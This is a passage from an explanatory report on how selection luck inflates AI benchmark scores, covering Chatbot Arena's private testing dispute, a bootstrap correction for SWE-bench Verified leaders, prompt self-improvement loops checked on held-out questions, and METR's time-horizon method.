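Retesting the chosen version separates its real lead from the luck that helped it get chosen. If Arena calculated a score from new votes alone, the luck of the first round would not affect it. In the third row of the table, the score would fall on average from 23.7 points above the average version to 16.9. The 6.8-point drop is due to luck, and the remaining lead is real. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) also suggests using independent confirmation data to separate selection from evaluation. Arena has the dated votes it would need to publish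 this comparison for every model it tested in private.

Singh and colleagues treat the whole excess as bias, including the part that more votes would not remove, which is the real difference between the versions. For 50 versions with a true spread of 20 points, they put the excess at about 56 points and note that most of it would remain however many votes came in. Real differences also account for most of the gain in their main simulation. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the noise from 3,000 votes. With that many votes for each version, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck.

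### The operator's reply

Arena made much the same objection in its public reply, pointing out that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Arena also used real votes to simulate a company testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. The highest-scoring one gained about 11 points, and Arena argued that even this would disappear as new users voted after release.

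The reply also disputed several other claims:

- The confidence intervals of the two identical Aya models overlapped, so their scores didn't show that the ratings were unreliable.
- Any provider could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. The paper's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose developers publish the trained model under a more restrictive licence.
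- Arena had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, so the policy wasn't secret.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree less than their argument suggests about how much luck can raise a score. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that publishing the best of 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, gains 17.7 points, and they agree that the gain vanishes with more votes. Their formula uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 versions. The exact multiple, 2.25, gives 14.3 points, not far from Arena's figure of 11.

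Arena was only partly right about the policy. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published described anonymous tests of unreleased models, whose results only the provider would see. But in its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that providers could test several versions, and LMArena later added a sentence saying so to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Outsiders could therefore have known about private testing without realizing that a company might test 27 versions.

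Arena had also said that it publishes only the scores of models that companies release. This policy stops a company from advertising one version with another version's score, but the company can still release whichever version scored highest. The programmer Simon Willison made this criticism at the time and argued that Arena had skipped the paper's most interesting point in its response.

### How well fresh votes remove the luck

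Arena's argument about fresh votes is correct if the score uses only those votes. If Arena instead adds them to the private votes, the gain from luck shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the private votes' share of the total. In Arena's example, this gain is 11 points after 3,000 private votes. After 2,000 fresh votes, the private votes are still 60% of the total and about 6.6 points of the gain remain. After 12,000 fresh votes, 2.2 points remain.

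Arena can exclude older votes from a model's score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. But its policy doesn't require this for models that companies have tested privately.

The luck in a model's score fades only as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in an average of ten or fewer contests between early March and late April 2025, so those models kept whatever luck was already in their scores. The leading models receive far more votes, so their luck fades faster. But a company usually announces its model's rank at release, when the score contains the most luck, and a record series built from those announcements would preserve that luck.

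More votes can't show whether an improvement matters outside the leaderboard. Meta first listed a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to human voters. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The customized version could have kept its advantage no matter how many more people voted, because new voters would have liked the same things about it.

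Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A model can therefore gain a lot on requests from the site without improving on another test. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had marked the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

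Even new votes can involve repeated questions. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company that had collected many earlier requests could therefore prepare for some later ones.

### Effects on trends and on comparisons between companies

The slope identity implies that private testing distorts the measured rate of progress only if the inflation it causes changes over time. Suppose that over two years companies went from testing one version to testing 27, and that their versions had a true spread of 10 points. Published scores would rise by about 24 points. About 7 of those would be luck, which would add 3.4 points a year to the measured slope. The other 17 would be real gains on this test, but from a wider search rather than better ways of building models. Doubling the number of versions to 54 would add only about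 3 more points, of which about 1 would be luck.

There is little evidence on whether the number of hidden versions has changed. In April 2025, Arena reported that it had hosted more than 400 public models and run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones. That is fewer than one private test per public model on average, so Meta's 27 were far from typical, but a single total can't show a trend. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was already common in 2024. That November, a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Google must have been developing at least two versions in parallel. But it published both scores, so this is weak evidence about versions that companies kept hidden.

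The noise in each score can change too. Arena used to list privately tested models after 2,000 votes, but by 2026 its stated minimum was 1,000, though it typically waits for more. If 27 identical versions are tested, the best score is expected to exceed their true score by about 16 points with 2,000 votes each and 22 with 1,000. But Arena had also been turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into contests between two models, and in May 2026 it began counting those votes, which it says narrow the confidence intervals. Without the number of private versions and the votes for each, outsiders can't tell whether inflation has risen or fallen.

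Comparisons between companies are affected even if nothing changes over time. If two companies are equally good at building models but one chooses from 27 versions and the other submits one, the first will lead by about 24 points on average in the example above. About 17 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the submitted models, but none of the lead shows that the first company is better at developing models. Arena replied that everyone had the same right to test, but the problem remains because some companies used that right far more than others.

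Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions there could have been before luck became a reasonable explanation for a model's lead, so a lead can be judged without knowing the actual number. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests instead of votes. Under one assumption about how similar the versions were, luck was not a reasonable explanation for the first-place model's lead with up to 17 hidden versions, but it was with 27. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were within ordinary noise even if nobody had tested any hidden versions.

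Yang and Chen estimate that 27 similar versions have only as many chances of a lucky score on a fixed test as 5 to 19 independent versions would. Luck probably has a larger effect on Chatbot Arena, because different people vote on each version.

### Private versions in 2026

Companies can still test several versions in private. Arena's policy as of April 30, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), sets no limit except the system's capacity, and Arena shares the results of private tests only with the provider. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has almost the same wording. Singh and colleagues had recommended a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither.

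Arena did introduce a warning label in September 2025. It now marks the score of any model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes have come in. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised a narrower but more precise rule, which would have marked a score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

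Arena has also tightened its rules on switching versions. To get a leaderboard score before its model is generally available, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. This addresses the problem with Llama 4, but it doesn't stop a company from picking its luckiest version and releasing exactly that one.

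According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test different numbers of versions depending on their needs, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and others. The "preliminary" label marks scores that include votes from before the release, but it doesn't show how many versions the company chose from.

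## SWE-bench Verified in 2025: new records compared with the luck of the leader

Outsiders can't see the private tests behind a Chatbot Arena rating, but the organizers of SWE-bench Verified give every entrant the same 500 tasks and publish which ones it solved. Those records are enough to estimate how much luck contributed to the top score and to compare that with the score's rise during 2025.

### The test and its leaderboard

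Each task is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that the developers of one of 12 public Python projects have already resolved. An agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes automated tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tasks in the original SWE-bench were hard or impossible to solve, so scores understated what agents could do. Human reviewers therefore picked 500 tasks with clear descriptions and correct tests. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points of the score.

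The leaderboard ranks whole systems, each a language model plus its scaffold. SWE-bench accepts scaffolds ranging from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. The choice of scaffold can change the score substantially. Anthropic reported 49% for its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What’s in a Benchmark?*, found 15 entries that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no other model, the best of which scored 62.8%. A rising record therefore shows that complete systems improved, but not necessarily that the models did.

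Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries on the leaderboard in September 2025, built on 59 distinct approaches. It had 173 entries by February 2026, when Xu and colleagues copied it. Two systems, both using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, shared first place with 79.2%.

### Estimating luck by redrawing the tasks

The leader's true score is unknown, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation of the top score with a bootstrap, a method that redraws data from the sample at hand to see how much the results vary. They start from a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry, with a 1 where the entry solved the task and a 0 where it failed. Then they proceed as follows:

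1. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, allowing the same row to come up more than once.
2. Score all 173 entries on the redrawn tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the new winner and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the redrawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73.

In symbols, with N tasks on the test and m in each redraw:

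estimated inflation = √(m/N) × average of (winner's redrawn score − same entry's original score)

The third step simulates the winner's curse. The redraw treats the original 500 tasks as the whole population, so each entry's original score counts as its true score. An entry that wins the redraw has usually benefited from which tasks were drawn, and subtracting its original score from its redraw score measures by how much. Drawing whole rows preserves the entries' tendency to solve and miss the same tasks.

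A score on 268 tasks is noisier than a score on 500, so the last step rescales the result to match the full test. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives a scaling factor of 0.73.

### Why the redraw has to be smaller than the test

An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws all 500 tasks, would underestimate the inflation when agents are equally good. Suppose one of two such agents scored a point higher because the tasks happened to suit it. The bootstrap treats that lead as a real difference in ability, so the lucky agent wins too many of the redraws. A longer test wouldn't fix this, because the lucky lead and the noise in the redraws would shrink at the same rate.

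With fewer tasks in each redraw, the noise grows relative to the lucky lead, so the two agents trade places at closer to the rate expected of equally able agents. A large, real lead remains despite the extra noise. Xu and colleagues prove that the method removes the main part of the bias as the test gets longer, provided the redraw becomes a shrinking share of the test. The proof also assumes that the entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which is only roughly true of real entries.

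The theory doesn't determine how small the redraw should be for a test of 500 tasks. Before looking at the results, Xu and colleagues set the size at N to the power 0.9, which gives 268 tasks. That is more than half the test, so some of the ordinary bootstrap's fault may remain. Much smaller redraws have the opposite fault, since they can make real differences in ability harder to detect.

In a simulation of two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse one won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average. The correction cut this error to 0.2 points. When the better model led by 10 points, picking the winner inflated the score by only about 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18, so it overcorrects slightly when the leader is far ahead.

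### The leaders' 0.9 points

The estimated inflation on SWE-bench Verified is 0.90 points, and correcting for it lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Because of the tie, this estimate averages the adjustments for first and second place. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points.

The order at the top is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed entry, which had scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its redraws, and put neighbouring entries in the same tier if all their ranges have a rank in common. This puts 13 entries in the top tier, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of the redraws.

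An agent's results on tasks from the same project may also be correlated, since an agent that handles a project's code well has an advantage on all of its issues. When Xu and colleagues made each project's tasks vary as a block, the first-place adjustment rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The size of the inflation is therefore more certain than how many entries could plausibly be the best.

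They applied the same method to 13 other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, including the smallest and largest adjustments.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
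| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest adjustments are for the two tests with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom has just 114 tasks, but its leader needs almost no correction because it is well ahead and close to a perfect score. Where the leaders are nearly tied, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring its expected inflation down to half a point.

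### Two checks on the correction

In the first check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves. They ranked the entries and calculated the correction on one half, then rescored the entries on the other. Since the second half played no part in choosing the winner, the winner's score on it is not inflated by the luck that helped it win. They repeated this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks.

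The winner's score in the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. The correction did worst on the LiveBench test of instruction following, where 3.2 of the 7.8 points of error remained. On Tau2 Airline, it subtracted 1.6 points too many.

The second check used 100 simulated leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.21 points, while the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. Even after the correction, the winner's score on any one leaderboard typically missed the true score by about 1.5 points.

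Both checks suggest that 0.90 is a low estimate. Inflation grows as the number of tasks falls, so the 1.96 points that Xu and colleagues found with 250 tasks correspond to about 1.4 points with 500, the same as in the simulation. When they tried smaller redraws on the real leaderboard, the first-place adjustment rose to as much as 1.91 points. A reasonable range for the inflation is therefore about 0.9 to 1.9 points, with 1.4 as a middle value.

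### Thirteen records and one climb

The 13 rises in the top score during 2025 had a median of 0.8 points. Seven were smaller than 0.90 points, the estimated inflation in the leading scores in early 2026. Luck might seem to account for much of the year's progress, since subtracting 0.90 points for each of the 13 records would remove 11.7 points in total.

Xu and colleagues don't say what the inflation means for the trend, but a rough calculation from the leaderboard's records is possible. The start-up CodeStory had reached 62.2% in late 2024. If the year starts from there, scores that Martinez and Franch list, together with the two highest on Xu and colleagues' leaderboard, give this series of records:

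62.8, 64.6, 65.4, 65.8, 70.0, 70.4, 70.6, 73.2, 74.4, 75.2, 76.8, 78.8, 79.2

In a reconstruction of SWE-bench Verified records in 2025, the top score rose 13 times, from 62.2% to 79.2%, a total of 17.0 points. The median rise was 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 were below 0.90 points.

*Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (Ganhotra, 2025) listed a top score of 55.0% in early January, in a table that didn't include CodeStory's result. Starting from that score would make the climb larger, at 24.2 points. The smaller climb is the stricter test because the same amount of luck is a larger share of it.

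Each record is a fresh score on the whole test, so a new leader's inflation replaces the old leader's instead of adding to it. Over the year, therefore:

measured climb = true climb + inflation at the end − inflation at the start

Inflation in the records between the first and last cancels out of the total climb, unlike the errors in the published gains in document search. The climb also doesn't depend on which scores in between count as records. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CORTEXA* reported a record of 68.2% that isn't in the series above. Adding it would increase the number of records to 14 and the median rise to 1.0 points, but the climb would still be 17.0 points.

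### How much of the year's climb could be luck

The inflation in the leading score is harder to estimate for the start of the year than for the end. CodeStory's 62.2% was 7.2 points above the best score in Ganhotra's table, and selecting the highest score adds little inflation when the leader is that far ahead. The cautious assumption is that CodeStory's score had no inflation, so all of the inflation at the end of the year counts as false progress. If CodeStory's score was inflated, luck contributed less to the measured gain over the year.

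Under this assumption, the next table compares three estimates of the final inflation with the total climb, the average climb per quarter (4.25 points) and the average climb per month (1.4 points).

| Estimate of final inflation | Points | Share of year's climb | Share of average quarter | Share of average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published adjustment for the tied leaders | 0.90 | 5% | 21% | 64% |
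| Split-half and simulation checks | 1.4 | 8% | 33% | 99% |
| Largest adjustment from smaller redraws | 1.91 | 11% | 45% | over 100% |

The luck of the leader could have added at most about a tenth to the measured rate of progress over the year, and probably added less. With the published adjustment, the true gain was at least 16.1 points, compared with a measured gain of 17.0.

If agents had made no progress in 2025 and all of the roughly 130 new entries had a true score of 62.2%, each measured score would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best entry would be expected to score about 5.6 points too high, which is a third of the actual climb. Luck adds less than that in practice because real entries succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

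The climb also has a margin of error, because a different set of 500 tasks might have suited the later agents more or less. This margin depends on how much the first and last agents' successes overlap. The standard error of the climb is 1.7 points if the last agent solved every task the first one did, and 2.8 points if their successes were unrelated. The climb is six times even the larger figure.

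Scores kept rising afterwards. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. This score comes from a separate series with different scaffolds, so it shouldn't be used to extend the trend line, but it would be hard to explain if the 2025 gains had been luck.

### A single month

Between June and July 17, 2025, the record rose by only four tasks. An agent from the small company Refact.ai held it in June with 74.4%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) reports that ByteDance held it by July 17 with 75.2%.

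If two agents disagree on one task in ten, the noise in the difference between their scores is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, which is as much as the record rose in an average month. If the agents were equally good, the newer one would then lead by at least 0.8 points in about 28% of fresh draws of tasks. ByteDance's agent may well have been better, but the score alone is weak evidence of that. The largest rise in the series, from 65.8% to 70.0%, is three times the noise and much harder to explain by luck.

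A change in how much luck inflates the top score can also distort a short-run trend more than a long-run one. If one entry is far ahead in June and several rivals have caught up by July, the July leader is more likely to owe its place to luck, and the record rises slightly faster than the systems actually improve.

Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new state of the art only when their lead is larger than the estimated inflation. This is sensible for a single claim, but a field's trend can be reliable even if most of its records fail this test.

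### Luck and tuning outside the correction

The bootstrap measures only luck in the draw of tasks and takes the submitted results as given. Since the tasks and their tests are public, a team can score its agent in private as often as it likes and submit the best run. Martinez and Franch note that submitters don't have to disclose how they obtained their results.

By Bjarnason and colleagues' figures for this benchmark, submitting the best of five runs would add 0.8 to 2.1 points to a score. If every team had switched from one run to the best of five during 2025, the climb would be overstated by up to 2.1 points more. Adding that to the largest estimate of the inflation would bring the total overstatement to 4.0 points and leave a true climb of 13.0. Teams can also choose among other things, such as which company's servers run the model. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found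 that the same agent with the same model scored up to 1.2 points higher through one company's servers than through another's.

Repeated submissions could also lead to overfitting to the test set. By July 2025, 46 submitters had made 99 entries, an average of 2.15 each. Redrawing the tasks can't detect this overfitting, because every redraw comes from the same tasks that the submitter used for tuning.

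The correction also doesn't account for contamination (test material in the training data), for the same reason. The developers' original fixes are public, and models trained later have had more opportunity to learn them, which could make the trend line too steep. Neither the redraws nor the calculation of the year's climb shows how large this effect could be.

By default, SWE-bench now shows a comparison in which every model runs in the same simple agent. This removes differences in scaffold, but the top score among the 41 entries still needs an adjustment of 1.09 points for luck. The agent has also changed over time. According to SWE-bench, results from the agent's first and second major releases are not necessarily comparable, so some of the apparent progress in a trend line that spans both could come from the change of agent.

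## Self-improvement loops: many noisy choices checked against a held-out test

Nobody knows the true scores of the agents on SWE-bench Verified, so estimates of how much luck contributed to its record scores depend on statistical assumptions. Researchers can check such estimates more directly by running a long chain of noisy choices themselves and holding out extra questions to measure the real improvement. Hu and Tang (2026) did this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that rewrite their own instructions.

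### How the loop works

A language model's answers depend partly on the written instruction it receives before each question. Hu and Tang started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, or generation, the model saw the current instruction (the incumbent) and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored each version on a fixed set of n questions, the selection set. The best new version replaced the incumbent if it scored higher. The main runs lasted 20 generations and used the same selection set throughout.

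Hu and Tang kept another 600 questions out of the loop to estimate each instruction's true accuracy. These estimates are noisy too, but the estimated difference in accuracy between two instructions has a standard error of only about 1.5 to 2 points.

The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The main study used small Qwen2.5 models, with eight runs for each combination of settings. Hu and Tang fixed its design and hypotheses before the first run.

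Greedy acceptance means keeping any version that scores higher. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules. One required a statistically significant gain. Under another, they picked the version that scored best on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Under a third, they combined the measured gain with evidence from earlier runs on how often new versions help, and accepted a version only if its expected true gain was positive.

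*PACE* (2026) proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1, bets half of it on each question where only one of the two instructions leads to a correct answer, and accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, so acceptance takes at least eight wins, which is rare with a selection set of 16. According to *PACE*, testing each change separately makes it unnecessary to correct for the number of rounds. Hu and Tang object that the error guarantee covers one fixed candidate on fresh questions, and that picking the best of four versions first, or reusing the questions, voids it.

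### Measured gains and true gains

The table compares the gain on the selection set with the gain on the held-out test after 19 generations. It shows averages over 151 runs for each of the two smaller sizes and 55 for the largest. The runs come from the main study and from tests with larger or newer models.

| Questions in selection set (n) | True gain | Gain measured by the loop | Overstatement |
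|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 | 17.0 | 10.8 |
| 64 | 9.6 | 15.7 | 6.1 |
| 256 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 1.8 |

The loops with 256 questions improved more than twice as much as those with 16, although all three groups looked about equally successful by their own scores. Part of the difference in true improvement comes from the mix of runs, since the first two rows include the stricter acceptance rules and the last row includes only greedy loops. Among greedy loops in the main study, the true gain averaged about 7 points with 16 questions and 12 with 256. Inflation in the second half of the run averaged 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256. The noisiest loops therefore improved the least but appeared to improve the most, by roughly 21 points compared with 13 or 14.

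Because the selection set stays the same, the loop's own scores overstate total progress by the inflation at the end minus the inflation at the start, as on SWE-bench Verified. With 16 questions, inflation averaged 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3, 11.8 in generations 4 to 10, and 13.6 after that. A trend line through these scores would be much too steep at first, but the error in its slope would shrink as the inflation levelled off.

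Errors can keep adding up if the loop draws new selection questions in every generation. Suppose each new version is 1 point less accurate than the current one. Some will still score higher by chance, and a greedy loop will accept them. Every accepted change shows a measured gain, while true accuracy drops by a point each time. This is a more extreme version of what happened in document search, where published gains implied progress that hadn't occurred.

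Luck also makes up a larger share of the measured gain when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection questions, the measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell 1.5 points on TREC and rose 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 questions, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

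### How much of a lead is real

Hu and Tang use a simple model to predict how much of the best version's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the new versions' true accuracies, and v the noise variance from a single question. On average, the true share of the best version's measured lead over the other new versions is

s² / (s² + v/n)

The lead divides between real differences and luck in the same way as for the private versions on Chatbot Arena. With realistic values for these tasks (s of 7 points and v of 0.1), 44% of the lead is real with 16 questions and 93% with 256. If s is only 1 point, about 2% of the lead is real with 16 questions.

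The formula predicted the actual share well, with an average error of 6 percentage points across nine combinations of model, task and software, using 8 to 256 questions. With 16 questions, the actual share ranged from 1% to 51%.

A loop can estimate this ratio from its own records and multiply each accepted version's lead by it, a correction called shrinkage. With 16 questions, shrinkage reduced the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but for greedy loops, the average error for a given model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage corrected too much on TREC, where the first new versions brought large real gains, and too little on the other two tasks.

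Shrinkage can't remove an error that all the new versions share. If the 16 questions happen to suit the incumbent's general approach, they probably suit its rewrites too, and all the scores are too high by a similar amount. This shared error cancels out when the versions are compared, so it doesn't affect the estimated ratio.

### Scoring the result on fresh questions

Scoring the first and last instructions on questions that the loop has never used is more reliable and eliminates the average overstatement. With 64 fresh questions, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to choose between versions.

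The resulting estimate for a single loop still has a typical error of 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own measurement and 10.7 after shrinkage. Since the average true gain was only 6.2 points, 64 fresh questions are often too few to tell whether a particular loop worked. If the errors are independent, averaging over 100 loops would reduce the error of the fresh-question estimate to about 0.6 points, but the average of the loops' own measurements would still be 10.8 points too high.

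With 256 selection questions, a loop's own measurement had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a test of 64 fresh questions. So a small bias can cause less error than the noise of a short test, at least when judging a single result.

Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, with 16 validation questions as the selection set. The validation scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. GEPA's developers had reported accuracy on separate test sets, so their published gains don't contain this error. But two papers about the same program could report very different progress if one used validation scores and the other used held-out scores.

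### Lock-in and lost progress

Noise also affects which changes the loop keeps, so it can slow real improvement. One way is lock-in, where an incumbent with a lucky score blocks better successors. Suppose an instruction is really 60% accurate but gets 12 of the 16 selection questions right. A new version that is 70% accurate will typically get about 11 right, so the loop will usually reject it. A lucky score in a record series only hides progress until another system beats it, but in a loop it can prevent progress, because every new version starts from the incumbent.

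Lock-in is hard to measure. In runs with 256 selection questions, the share of new versions that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. This suggests the loop was rejecting real improvements, but nearly all of the late gains on the held-out questions were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within that test's noise.

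An incumbent with an inflated score also blocks changes for the worse. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the incumbent, depending on the model and task. In a small experiment on TREC with 64 selection questions, Hu and Tang drew new questions each generation, so the incumbent could not keep a lucky score from an earlier one. The loops accepted about twice as many changes, but ended with a true gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With only three runs of each kind, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that removing lock-in can do more harm than good when most proposals are bad.

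The effect of selection set size is the clearest sign that noise slows progress. On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. A larger set made no clear difference on GSM8K or Banking77, where greedy loops in the main study gained at most about 3 points with any number of questions.

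But a larger selection set requires more evaluations, 16 times as many for 256 questions as for 16. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA a fixed number of evaluations, its true gain on TREC was about 19 points whether it had 16, 64 or 256 validation questions. The smaller sets were noisier, but GEPA could try many more instructions with them.

Stricter acceptance rules did not solve the problem. With 16 questions, the significance test accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC, and the true gain fell by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. The other two rules finished about 2 points below greedy acceptance on average, though neither difference was statistically significant. Avoiding false gains therefore also meant losing real ones. For measuring progress accurately, a fresh final score matters more than a strict rule for each step.

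### Tuned instructions on 11 models

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in a single search rather than a chain of changes. The researchers tuned the instructions given to 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) for the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The 11 models, two subjects, two tuning methods and four budgets made 176 combinations. Each search produced a shortlist of instructions, which the researchers scored on questions the tuner had not used.

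A common practice is to report the score of the best instruction on the shortlist. Across the two subjects and two tuning methods, that score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value. In 67 of the 176 combinations, it led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had helped, judged by the same reference.

Their proposed correction, called SIREN, randomly splits the evaluation questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the shortlisted instructions, giving more weight to higher scores, and the other half to calculate their weighted average score. It then averages the ten results. Since different questions determine the weights and the score, an instruction can't benefit twice from the same luck. SIREN gave the wrong answer about tuning in only 9 combinations.

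However, much of the 1 to 3 points may be real. With the study's settings, SIREN weights two instructions that differ by 5 points almost equally, at about 1.05 to 1. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to the average score of the whole shortlist. The best instruction should beat that average even without luck. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with a target that matched its own way of choosing, the best instruction's score was only 0.22 points too high. Both methods were then right about tuning in 165 of the 176 combinations.

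The 0.22 figure is probably too low, because this analysis treats scores on the evaluation questions as true ability and so leaves out luck in which questions the researchers had. The inflation from luck is therefore probably between 0.2 points and the full 1 to 3.

A simulation avoids this uncertainty by making all the candidates equally good. On 500 questions, reporting the best of three candidates added 1.5 points to the score, the best of ten added 3.1, and the best of 50 added 4.0. In 94% of cases, a team that tried 50 candidates appeared to beat an equally good team that tried three. If a field moved from three candidates to 50 over five years, its measured progress would overstate real progress by 0.5 points a year. SIREN's average error in these simulations was at most 0.3 points.

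### How a research field differs from a loop

A self-improvement loop has one incumbent, one selection set and one rule for accepting changes. In a research field, many teams work from different starting points, so one method with a lucky score can't block all of them. The field could still get stuck behind a lucky score if journals and conferences accept only methods that beat the published record, because a better method with an ordinary score would then look like a failure.

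Researchers also use several tests, and a system that was lucky on one is unlikely to be equally lucky on the others. This protects the measured trend if researchers report all the tests, but gives them more results to choose from if they don't. Replication, like the 64 fresh questions, provides a score that played no part in the original choices. The new ImageNet images and the standard re-evaluation of mathematical reasoning models are both examples. But such checks usually come months or years after the claims and cover only some of the published systems.

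Test size also matters. Most public benchmarks have far more than 16 questions, although a year's AIME contest has only 30. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so it is closer to the loops with 256 questions, where the overstatement was about 11% of the measured gain. That is similar to the largest estimate of how much luck contributed to the benchmark's rise in 2025.

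## METR's time horizon: wide error bars on each model and a narrower one on the trend

SWE-bench Verified relies on teams to submit their own results, and its scores can't exceed 100%. METR, a research nonprofit, runs the models itself and measures progress by their 50% time horizon, which has no upper limit. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model usually finishes much faster.

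### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

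1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 timed attempts, but estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and software marks the results.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.
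4. They plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line.

The curve in the third step is

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

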